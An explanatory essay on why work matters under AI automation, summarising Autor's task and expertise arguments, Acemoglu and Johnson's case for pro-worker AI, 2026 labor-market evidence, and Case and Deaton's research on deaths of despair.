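# Why work matters under AI automation: the views of Autor, Acemoglu, Johnson, Case and Deaton

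## Autor on why jobs survive automation and how AI could spread expertise

Several prominent economists think economics textbooks leave out much of what work does. Wages determine who gets a share of what an economy produces, employers' need for labor gives ordinary people some bargaining power, and steady jobs support families and towns. The textbooks usually treat work only as time people give up to earn money for the things they want to buy. That implies that if machines produced everything people consume, there would be no need for jobs, only for some way to hand out the goods.

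David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that work pays well when it draws on scarce expertise, and that AI could either spread that expertise to more people or strip it of its value. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, also at MIT, argue that a technology helps or harms workers depending on the direction firms and governments push it. Anne Case and Angus Deaton, both of Princeton, link rising deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol among less educated Americans to a loss of good jobs that began long before today's AI.

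### Why machines did not end employment

Predictions that machines will end work are old. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a national commission because productivity was rising so fast that it might outrun the demand for labor. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, asked why such predictions kept failing. The share of Americans in paid work rose over the 20th century, even though engineers design most workplace machines to save labor and the machines do save it.

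Autor explains that a job consists of many tasks, or units of work, such as diagnosing a fault or filing a form. Automation transfers tasks from workers to machines or software, but seldom all of a job's tasks at once. The tasks left to people usually become more valuable because the machine does the rest, a relation economists call complementarity.

Autor illustrates this with a model by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production in the model is a chain of steps, and one failed step ruins the product. If nine of ten steps each succeed 90% of the time, all nine succeed together only 39% of the time. Raising the reliability of the tenth step, done by a person, from 80% to 90% then adds about 4 percentage points to the share of good products. If machines raise the other nine steps to 99%, the same improvement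 in the tenth adds about 9 points. The argument holds only if the tenth step still requires a person.

Bank tellers are Autor's best-known example, which he takes from the economist James Bessen. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. The number of tellers still grew from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, though they made up a smaller share of a larger workforce. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks then opened more of them, helped by deregulation, and the number of urban branches rose by over 40%. Cutting tellers per branch by a third while adding 40% more branches would reduce the total number of tellers by only about 7%. The remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and credit cards.

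Autor warns against treating tellers as typical, because demand can grow too little to preserve jobs in an industry that automates. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. Machinery made farmers far more productive, but people eat only so much, and households spent a shrinking share of their income on food. Overall employment held up because families spent the money on other things, which other people had to produce. Cars, similarly, put blacksmiths and stable hands out of work but created customers for roadside motels.

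People's wants have so far grown along with output. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but few people would choose to do so.

Labor supply then determines how much of the gain reaches wages. If many people can do the tasks that remain, newcomers enter the occupation and hold pay down. Autor cites a study of American real estate brokers, which found that so many people entered the trade as house prices rose that average earnings did not increase. He also writes that no economic law ensures that every adult can earn a living.

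### Polanyi's paradox and the hollow middle

For most of their history, computers could only do tasks whose steps a programmer had written down, and people know much that they cannot write down. As the philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi put it, "We know more than we can tell." Autor calls the resulting limit on automation Polanyi's paradox. His examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph, which people can do even though nobody can state the full rules for doing them.

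Computers took over many of the tasks that follow explicit rules, which were common in middle-paid work such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory production. People kept doing the work that relied on judgment and persuasion, at the top of the pay scale, and the work that relied on dexterity and ordinary conversation, such as cleaning and home care, at the bottom. Four middle-skill groups (sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs) fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Middle-paid occupations also shrank as a share of employment in all 16 European countries for which Autor had figures.

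The same three forces explain why pay rose at the top but not at the bottom. Computers helped doctors and lawyers directly, demand for their services kept growing, and a newcomer needed five to ten years of study to compete with them. A janitor gained little from a computer, and almost anyone could become one, including a clerk who had just lost an office job. So automation did not reduce the number of jobs, but it made many of them worse. After 2000, employment in these manual services grew faster while their wages fell.

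Autor closed the essay by writing that if machines did make human labor superfluous, "our chief economic problem will be one of distribution, not of scarcity." Market economies distribute income mainly by paying people for scarce skills. Without that scarcity, a society could be immensely rich but have no settled way to decide who owns the wealth. In 2015 he considered this outcome remote, and sided with the economist Herbert Simon, who had dismissed automation as a "bogeyman" in 1966.

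### What changes when machines learn tacit knowledge

Machine learning offers a way around Polanyi's paradox. Nobody can define a chair well enough for a conventional program to recognize every chair, but a machine-learning program can infer what chairs have in common from a large set of labeled pictures. Autor recognized this in 2015, but he found the results erratic and expected most tasks that need judgment and common sense to stay with people. That expectation is now out of date, because language models can write persuasive paragraphs on request.

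Autor (2024) builds a new argument on this change in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, an essay he wrote for the magazine *Noema* under the title *How AI Could Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. He begins with what determines the pay for expertise. Expertise is the know-how a task requires, and it earns high pay only if the task is worth doing and few people can do it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both save lives by preventing collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Most controllers could start work as crossing guards immediately, while a crossing guard would need years of training to work in a control tower.

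Computers, on his account, made this kind of inequality worse, although optimists had expected easier access to information to flatten hierarchies. The information made doctors, lawyers, engineers and managers more productive because they had the training and authority to make decisions with it. Computers also eliminated much of the clerical and production work that had paid a decent wage to people without degrees, and many of those people ended up in low-paid service jobs.

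Autor argues that AI could reverse the pattern because it can support judgment. With guidance from software, workers who have solid training but not an elite degree could make decisions that professionals make now. Services such as medicine and legal advice would become cheaper, and the workers would earn more.

His main example, which doesn't involve AI, is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients, interpret tests and prescribe drugs. Only physicians once did these things. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States rose from about 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, when their median pay was $125,900. Electronic medical records helped, but Autor gives most of the credit to the nurses and doctors who created the training programs and the certificate and then fought the physicians' lobby over the rules of medical practice.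 The case is good evidence that people below the top of a profession can do some of its most demanding work and earn a good living from it. It also suggests that a capable tool would not be enough without changes in licensing.

Autor also does not think AI can replace training. He compares it to home-repair videos. An electrician can learn from one how to handle an unfamiliar fuse box, but an amateur following it may start a fire. Experts can misuse AI too. In an experiment he cites, AI predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the participating radiologists, yet access to them did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses. The doctors often overrode the AI's confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones.

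Autor calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable," and says that the outcome depends on choices by companies, governments and workers' organizations. He also accepts evidence that automation has lately outpaced the creation of new work, meaning jobs that require new kinds of expertise.

The essay makes one firm prediction, that rich countries will run out of workers before they run out of jobs because birth rates have fallen. This prediction is weaker than it looks, because birth rates determine the number of future workers, but the number of jobs depends on how many tasks employers still need people for. The essay's description of AI is also out of date. Autor described AI as good at judgment but unreliable with facts and rules, which left people an obvious role. Models have since also become strong at rule-bound work such as mathematics and programming.

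### Which tasks the machine takes

If AI takes over only some of a job's tasks, whether the people in that job gain depends on which tasks it takes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, model this with two main assumptions. The first is that a worker can do every task up to a certain level of expertise and none above it. The second is that each worker in an occupation must perform all the tasks in it that machines have not taken. In the model, if automation removes the expert tasks, less expert people can enter, so employment rises and pay falls. If it removes the simple tasks, the job becomes more specialized, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

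Their example compares two kinds of clerk whose jobs both seemed likely to disappear when computers arrived. Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and filing, leaving them with problem-solving, such as difficult reconciliations. It also took over inventory clerks' record-keeping and price calculations, which had been the skilled part of their work, leaving them to count stock and fill shelves.

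| Occupation (United States) | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 they earned about a third less. A simple count of tasks lost to computers would not have shown this reversal.

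Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task required by how rare and specialized the words in its official description were, then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018. In occupations where the remaining work came to require more expertise, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. They acknowledge another possible explanation for the employment result, which is that software may have made accounting clerks so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

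The inventory clerks are a difficult case for the 2024 essay's optimistic argument. A technology that lets more people do expert work makes that expertise less scarce, and scarcity is half the reason it paid well. Newcomers may still gain if the new job, even at its reduced wage, is better than their old one. Nurse practitioners did well because their work still requires a master's degree, whereas almost anyone can take a job stocking shelves. AI could create jobs of either kind, depending on how much expertise the work still requires after software takes over part of it.

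Autor's view of the risk has also shifted. Autor and Thompson (2026) consider two broad scenarios in *Beyond Job Displacement*. In one, new forms of expertise keep appearing, but the people who gain them are usually not those whose skills have lost their value. In the other, a possibility Autor had set aside in 2015, machines eliminate the economic value of human expertise, which would threaten democratic stability as well as incomes.

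### Two experiments

If AI can even out differences in expertise, a less educated worker with a good AI assistant should perform nearly as well as a better educated one. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested this on 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. Participants read an email from a fictional boss about a business in trouble, studied a short report with a figure and a table, and replied with a diagnosis and a solution. The researchers gave some participants, chosen at random, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

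Without the assistant, the more educated group (people who had completed more than half of a degree after high school) scored 0.548 standard deviations above the less educated group, which puts their average member at roughly the 71st percentile of the less educated group. With the assistant, the gap was 0.139 standard deviations, so AI closed three-quarters of it. Both groups improved, and less educated people with AI did far better than more educated people without it.

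Cruces and colleagues then took the AI assistant away and asked everyone about the problem they had just worked on. Less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.171 standard deviations, but they still trailed the more educated AI users by 0.200. The session took about 20 minutes and tested understanding of only one problem, so it could not show whether using AI this way makes anyone an expert.

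*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Autor ran with Google researchers. It followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, long enough to look for learning. The researchers gave an AI drafting tool to 90 randomly chosen lawyers, and the other 43 worked without it. Outside patent attorneys graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Lawyers with the tool scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without it after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90 days.

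At the end, the lawyers corrected an error-filled patent draft without AI. Among lawyers with at least seven years of experience, those who had spent the three months with the tool outscored those without it by 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them scored very well or very poorly. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*, that AI had proved "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer."

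According to Lichtenberg, Google conducted the trial, paid its direct costs and supplied the tool, and Autor's six co-authors are Google employees. The firms in the trial draft patents for Google, and Autor holds a visiting fellowship there. Google described the paper as Autor's independent research. Google sells AI and had no obvious interest in finding that junior staff learn nothing from using it, so its funding gives more reason to doubt the drafting gains than to doubt that finding.

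The small sample is a bigger problem. Park (2026) points out in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper, that only 24 junior lawyers took the final test and just 7 of them had worked without AI. In a simple comparison of groups that small, the margin of uncertainty (one standard error) is about 0.45 standard deviations, as large as the whole gain among the senior lawyers. The trial could therefore have missed a real gain or loss in the juniors' skill, and "skill-disequalizer" is a strong term for what the data can support. The finding on drafts is firmer, as is the lesson that good work done with a tool doesn't reliably show skill without it.

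### Employment in 2026

Both experiments gave people a task and an AI tool to help with it, but an employer could instead use the tool to do the task and hire nobody. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, makes this objection to all the studies in which AI helps the weakest workers most. Junior and senior staff do different work in a real firm. A new associate drafts memos while a partner deals with clients, and AI is better at drafting memos than at dealing with clients. Lichtinger and a co-author studied American résumés and job postings and found that junior employment dropped sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed.

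Payroll evidence from 2026 also suggests weaker job prospects for young people in AI-exposed occupations, with little sign of trouble for workers as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount.

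If AI is the cause, this threatens Autor's hopes more directly than mass unemployment would. The lawyers who clearly gained from AI had at least seven years of experience, and people get that experience in junior jobs. A firm that saves money by hiring fewer beginners bears only a small part of the harm when experienced staff become scarce a decade later.

The cause is still in dispute. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed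 on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month across the United States (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). That count excludes jobs that firms decided not to advertise.

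## Acemoglu and Johnson on steering AI toward workers

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, agree with Autor that pay depends on which tasks machines take over. They add that this is a choice, usually made by people other than the workers who do those tasks. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that any technology that raises output per worker will eventually raise wages too.

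### Why higher productivity may not raise wages

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) restates the book's argument in economists' terms. A firm decides whether to hire based on marginal productivity, the output that one more worker would add. The bandwagon belief relies on average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers. Suppose ten people make 100 shirts a day, and a machine then lets two people make 200. Average output rises from 10 shirts per worker to 100. But if a third worker would have nothing to do, the owner has no reason to hire one or to offer higher pay.

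Wages therefore rise only if firms need more workers. That can happen because lower prices help an industry or the businesses that buy from it grow, or because the technology creates new tasks. Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains, through unions, the vote or the chance of a job elsewhere.

Workers fare especially badly under what Acemoglu and Johnson call so-so automation, which displaces people but saves little. Self-checkout machines are an example. The store employs fewer cashiers, but customers do the scanning and groceries get hardly any cheaper. Shoppers then have little extra money to spend on things that would create jobs for the cashiers. A much better machine could hurt workers less, because it would make people richer and they would spend more.

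Acemoglu and Johnson hold that powerful people's visions of progress largely determine which technologies engineers build and how firms use them. Acemoglu gave the example of carmakers in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an episode of Tyler Cowen's podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. Japanese and South Korean carmakers redesigned jobs to give workers new tasks when they brought in robots, but American carmakers mostly did not.

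### The handloom weavers

The British cotton industry at first seemed to confirm the bandwagon belief. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. The new machines displaced spinners, but cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers, who still worked by hand, usually at home. Between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings in a four-day week.

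Factory owners then mechanized weaving too. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and its buying power more than halved. Few handloom weavers could move to the new factories, which employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, when there were 240,000 handloom weavers. Average pay across the cotton industry fell by almost half in those years, while its productivity rose sharply.

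The power loom can't explain all of this. Piece rates for cloth were falling soon after 1800, and in 1813 there were still about 88 handloom weavers for every power loom. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so the boom had attracted thousands of newcomers, and the number of weavers kept growing even as pay fell. This fits Autor's argument about scarcity, because the machines arrived in a trade that was already overcrowded.

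Weavers also could do little to fight back. The law barred them from bargaining collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. In August 1819 the authorities used force to break up a rally of perhaps 60,000 people for political reform in Manchester. David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told Parliament that year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all of labor's work, "there would be no demand for labor."

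Lost income was only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Johnson draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who described how weavers had set their own hours and worked beside their families, while factory workers worked long, supervised shifts. By 1820 factory work paid more than handloom weaving, yet most weavers stayed at their looms. Some historians take this as proof of how much the weavers valued their independence. Acemoglu and Johnson think independence was part of the reason, but point out that the weavers had few other jobs to go to.

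Estimates of how much wages rose across the British economy between 1770 and 1833 range from 8% to 40%. Historians broadly agree that a steady rise began in the mid- or late 1830s, and workers shared more widely in growth after about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson credit new kinds of work in railways, engineering, repair and offices, together with the spread of voting rights and trade unions. Both changes came in the same decades, so it is hard to know whether either would have been enough alone. A weaver aged 20 in 1806 would have been about 50 when wages in general began to rise steadily, and his own trade never recovered.

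### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Johnson and Autor want AI to create work, as the railways did. They outlined the idea in a 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, and developed it in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). They call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do. They sort technologies into five kinds and predict how each affects the value of expertise and the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers.

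| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: makes workers better at their current tasks | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: makes machines better at their current tasks | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation: moves tasks from workers to machines | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
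| New task-creating: creates work that needs new expertise | Fiber-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-leveling: lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Fingertip blood-oxygen meter | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |

Better tools can raise or lower workers' earnings because they increase output but also lower prices. An electrician who installs twice as much cable earns less if the price of each installation falls by more than half.

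Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States was $79,000 in 2024. One of them, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through each repair. Airlines would no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training, so wages would fall even if airlines hired more people.

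The AMT Assistant (AMT is the trade's abbreviation for these mechanics) helps trained mechanics by suggesting tests, filling in paperwork and generating practice cases. Mechanics could diagnose rare faults that they couldn't before, which counts as new work. Beginners would also catch up with veterans sooner and compete with them, so the tool is partly expertise-leveling.

The tool AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. Demand for that work is growing and hardly anyone does it yet, so the mechanics who move into it don't displace other workers. It is the only tool that passes the test without reservation, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases may be rare.

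In 2024, Autor hoped that AI would let people without elite degrees do professional work. That is expertise-leveling, and he and his co-authors now class its effect on workers as ambiguous. Ride-hailing apps, for example, made it unnecessary to know a city's streets, which opened driving to many more people. But between 2000 and 2018, the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average.

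The economist Joshua Gans finds the definition paradoxical because expanding what workers can do tends to make their expertise less scarce. He compares AI that levels expertise to education. Universal schooling removed the premium that people once earned for being able to read, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers.

New tasks can avoid the paradox only for a time. Demand for spacecraft mechanics may at first grow faster than people can learn the trade, but Liftoff's first trainees would later face competition from people trained on a better version. The comparison with schooling is harder to answer. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a technology can fail their test and still be worth having, which makes "pro-worker" a misleading name for the test.

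Their real examples don't fit the definition well either. A Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts speech to text and back, so that riders with hearing impairments could phone customers. The tool clearly helped these riders, closing the gap between their customer reviews and those of other riders, but phoning customers wasn't a new task. Another example, an assistant from Schneider Electric, reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages.

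### The labor share and new work

Between 1981 and 2016, labor's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% to 46%. Average pay equals value added per worker multiplied by the labor share, so value added per worker had to grow by 61% to keep average pay from falling. In the economy as a whole, labor's share fell from 58% to 52%.

The labor share of income rose in the United States during the first eight decades of the 20th century, although automation alone should have been reducing it since the 1700s. The share is also higher in rich, heavily automated regions than in most poorer ones. In 2020 it was 60.5% in Northern America and 51% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the creation of new kinds of work. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 held occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

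Until about 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices, so it replaced jobs lost to machines with similar ones. Since then, new work has appeared mostly in professional, technical and managerial occupations, which often require a degree, so few displaced machinists or typists could move into it.

Cowen disputes the link between automation and the labor share. He told Acemoglu that a recent study of France found no such effect, and that the US labor share fell only from 62% to 60% if pay in company stock counts as labor income. Acemoglu replied that the evidence is clear for individual firms and industries, but that shifts between industries complicate the national figures. He also agreed that a lower labor share need not mean lower wages. The manufacturing figure is therefore better evidence about workers in automating industries than about workers in general.

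### Why firms might choose the wrong AI

*The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if tools that make workers more capable are profitable, firms should already want them. It asks what market failure would justify government action. It also argues that officials know too little to pick the right technologies, and that if AI raises productivity, higher wages will eventually follow. Higher wages can take decades to arrive, as they did for British weavers, but the question about market failure is fair.

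Acemoglu and colleagues' best answer concerns workers whose special knowledge earns them more than they could get elsewhere. Suppose a firm divides $100 into $60 for its staff and $40 for its owners. A machine that makes the staff replaceable reduces the total to $90 but lets the owners cut the staff's share to $40. The owners now get $50, so they will buy the machine even though it makes the economy poorer. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn this kind of premium.

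Acemoglu and colleagues also see problems among the companies that develop AI. The largest already sell automation software, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. Many developers also see the field's highest goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. However, Acemoglu and colleagues rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment as evidence that this leaves too little pro-worker AI.

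One of their nine proposed policies is to equalize taxes on labor and software. American tax law taxes a firm more heavily when it hires people than when it buys software to do the same work. A firm can therefore save money by automating even when the software is slightly worse than the worker, which encourages so-so automation. Equal rates would remove that incentive without requiring officials to guess which technologies will succeed. Gans is therefore too harsh on the tax proposal when he dismisses the nine policies as a laundry list with no clear connection to a market failure.

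Another proposal would give workers legal rights over their expertise. Firms increasingly train AI on the work of their own skilled employees, who may be helping to build their replacements. If firms had to pay for that expertise, automation would cost them more and workers would have more reason to keep learning.

Governments could also use their power as customers. Public insurance programs paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023. If they reimbursed nurse practitioners for care they provide with AI, developers would have a reason to design tools for nurses. A 2009 law steered technology in this way by offering hospitals money to adopt electronic records and penalizing those that did not. Adoption then spread from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. But officials knew what they wanted hospitals to buy, and it is harder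 to know which AI tools to pay for when nobody has built them yet.

Looser licensing rules, like those nurse practitioners fought for, would let nurse practitioners and paralegals do more of the work that the law now reserves for doctors and lawyers. But the policy would encourage expertise-leveling, and some doctors and lawyers would be worse off.

The hardest problem for any such policy is that an employer can use the same software to support workers or to control them. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results by camera, with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss Flex delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology and say the difference is the intention behind it. They cannot predict which use will prevail. A subsidy for the software would not ensure that it supports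 workers, because an employer could change how it uses the tool after buying it. Cleaners could object more effectively if they had a union or other job offers.

Acemoglu told Cowen that he doesn't want a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker. He thinks change has to begin with the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role. This plan is modest given how strong he believes the incentives to automate are. The socialist magazine Jacobin defended him in *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) but called his proposals "all too vague."

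### How near is AGI?

Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AGI was distant and that AI was not ready to automate most expert work. They argued that an automated system has to be almost flawless, while an assistant only has to be useful.

AI has advanced quickly since then. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the complex code needed to run AI models. The independent evaluator METR also found rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,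 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

OpenAI's figure probably overstates the share of its research that agents can do, because researchers are likely to give agents the tasks that suit them. An agent that fails half the time also can't replace a researcher. Still, its success rate doubled in seven months, and a firm can tolerate many errors if checking an answer is much cheaper than producing one. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) set out the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while noting that people still set its research priorities.

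Acemoglu has changed his view only slightly. In a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he predicted that AI would be able to fully replace less than 5% of work within ten years. He compared AI with speech recognition, which brought consumers little benefit in the two decades after a commercial program reached 95% accuracy in 1997. That same month, he told Cowen that models had improved faster than he expected but that practical applications had developed "pretty sluggishly."

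"Distant" therefore covers both what AI can do and how soon employers will use it to replace people. The claim about ability now looks doubtful for software and AI research, while the claim about adoption has held up better, since American unemployment was still low in late 2026. But building applications is largely software work, where agents are improving fastest. Acemoglu acknowledges that agents could produce many ready-made business applications within two or three years, which he says would be a "game-changer."

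Acemoglu also questions whether the labs are approaching superintelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he suggested that they may be creating "distorted intelligence," which becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. Gans answered that an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted. The distinction may matter little for workers, because an employer can replace them with a system that sometimes malfunctions.

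If AGI came soon, the pro-worker program would lose its main remedy, which is creating new tasks for workers. New tasks raised wages in the past because only people could do them. An AI that outperformed people at most valuable work could probably learn a new task, such as servicing spacecraft, before mechanics did. Pro-worker tools might still help people in the years before AGI arrived, which would matter to someone in mid-career. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly argue that it would be foolish to prepare for only one future, because AGI's arrival is uncertain.

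The argument of *Power and Progress* holds even if AGI is near. If firms barely needed workers, the economy could be highly productive and still pay very little in wages, as Ricardo recognized in 1821. Workers would also have less power to claim a share of what the economy produced. British workers eventually gained their share partly through unions, which could stop production by striking. After AGI, a strike would stop very little production, so people would have to rely on the vote and on laws about who owns the machines.

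## Case and Deaton on what happens when work is lost

The handloom weavers lost their way of life as well as their income. Anne Case and Angus Deaton study a more recent loss of this kind, the decline since the 1970s in good jobs for Americans without a four-year college degree. They blame earlier automation, foreign competition and the cost of health insurance, so their evidence applies to AI only by analogy.

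### Deaths of despair

The annual death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54 fell from about 1,500 per 100,000 in 1900 to about 400 in 2000. According to RealClearPolicy's *Why Deaths of Despair Are Rising* (2020), the rate then began to rise among those without a degree. Case and Deaton traced much of the increase to suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease, which they named deaths of despair. In *Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism* (2020), they counted 158,000 such deaths in 2017. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, the death rate of white men aged 45 to 54 without a degree had risen 25% since the early 1990s, while that of graduates had fallen 40%.

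Case and Deaton group the three causes because people die of them, in a sense, by their own hand, and because it is often unclear whether they meant to die. In the Brookings podcast interview *Why is life expectancy falling faster for adults without a BA?* (2023), Case described a survey of patients revived after overdoses by an emergency department in Flint, Michigan. A large minority said they did not know whether they had meant to die.

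*Accounting for the Widening Mortality Gap between American Adults* (Case and Deaton, 2023) extended the figures to Americans of all races aged 25 to 84. The table gives age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people.

| Cause of death | No degree, 1992 | No degree, 2019 | Degree, 1992 | Degree, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6 | 45 | 2 | 7 |
| Suicide | 16 | 22 | 13 | 11 |
| Alcohol | 21 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
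| All three | 43 | 95 | 26 | 29 |

By 2021, during the pandemic, the combined rate had reached about 132 for people without a degree and 32 for graduates. At the death rates of 1992, a 25-year-old graduate could expect to live 2.6 years longer than a non-graduate. The gap was 6.3 years in 2019 and 8.5 in 2021. Deaths of despair account for only about a fifth of the widening of the gap in death rates up to 2019, but more than any other cause. Without their increase, the life expectancy of non-graduates would hardly have fallen between 2010 and the pandemic.

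The gap in death rates between adults with and without a degree may have widened partly because the group without one has changed. The share of adults with a degree rose from 22% in 1992 to 36% in 2021. If the additional graduates are healthier than the people who still don't get a degree, the average health of the group without one gets worse even if nobody's health has changed. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Caroline Hoxby used hypothetical numbers to show that this effect alone could widen the gap by 28% or 60%, depending on how the risk of death varies across the population. The actual gap more than doubled between 1992 and 2019, so even her larger figure would leave nearly half the increase unexplained.

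Case and Deaton also have a good test of the objection. Among women born between the early 1950s and the early 1960s, the share with a degree hardly changed, yet the gap in death rates still widened from one birth cohort to the next, by about as much as it did when college attendance was growing.

### From lost jobs to early deaths

Case and Deaton's explanation begins with wages. Inflation-adjusted median pay for men without a degree has been falling since the late 1970s, and so has the share of them with jobs. Employment among women without a degree rose until 2000 and then fell. The jobs that remain also offer fewer chances of promotion. In an interview with Frueh, *People Feel That Their Ability to Contribute to Society Has Been Terribly Thwarted* (2022), Case gave the example of hotel cleaners. A good cleaner who worked for a large hotel might once have moved to a desk job and then into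 management. Many hotels now hire cleaning companies instead, whose staff have no such route to promotion.

Fewer good jobs mean fewer marriages. Researchers who follow low-income families told Case that couples say they can't marry until one of them has a good job. Many live together instead, have a child, separate and start again with someone else, so they reach middle age without a stable family. Since 1990, marriage has declined much faster among people without a degree than among graduates.

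Ties outside the home have weakened too. Unions declined, and people without a degree became less likely to belong to a church. Case draws on Émile Durkheim, the 19th-century French sociologist who linked suicide to the loss of social ties. She told Frueh that people without a degree feel unable to contribute to society, and that some turn to drugs, alcohol or suicide as the things that gave their lives structure disappear.

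In their 2023 paper, Case and Deaton document most of these declines and show that pain and mental distress rose faster among non-graduates. They do not try to prove that one decline causes the next.

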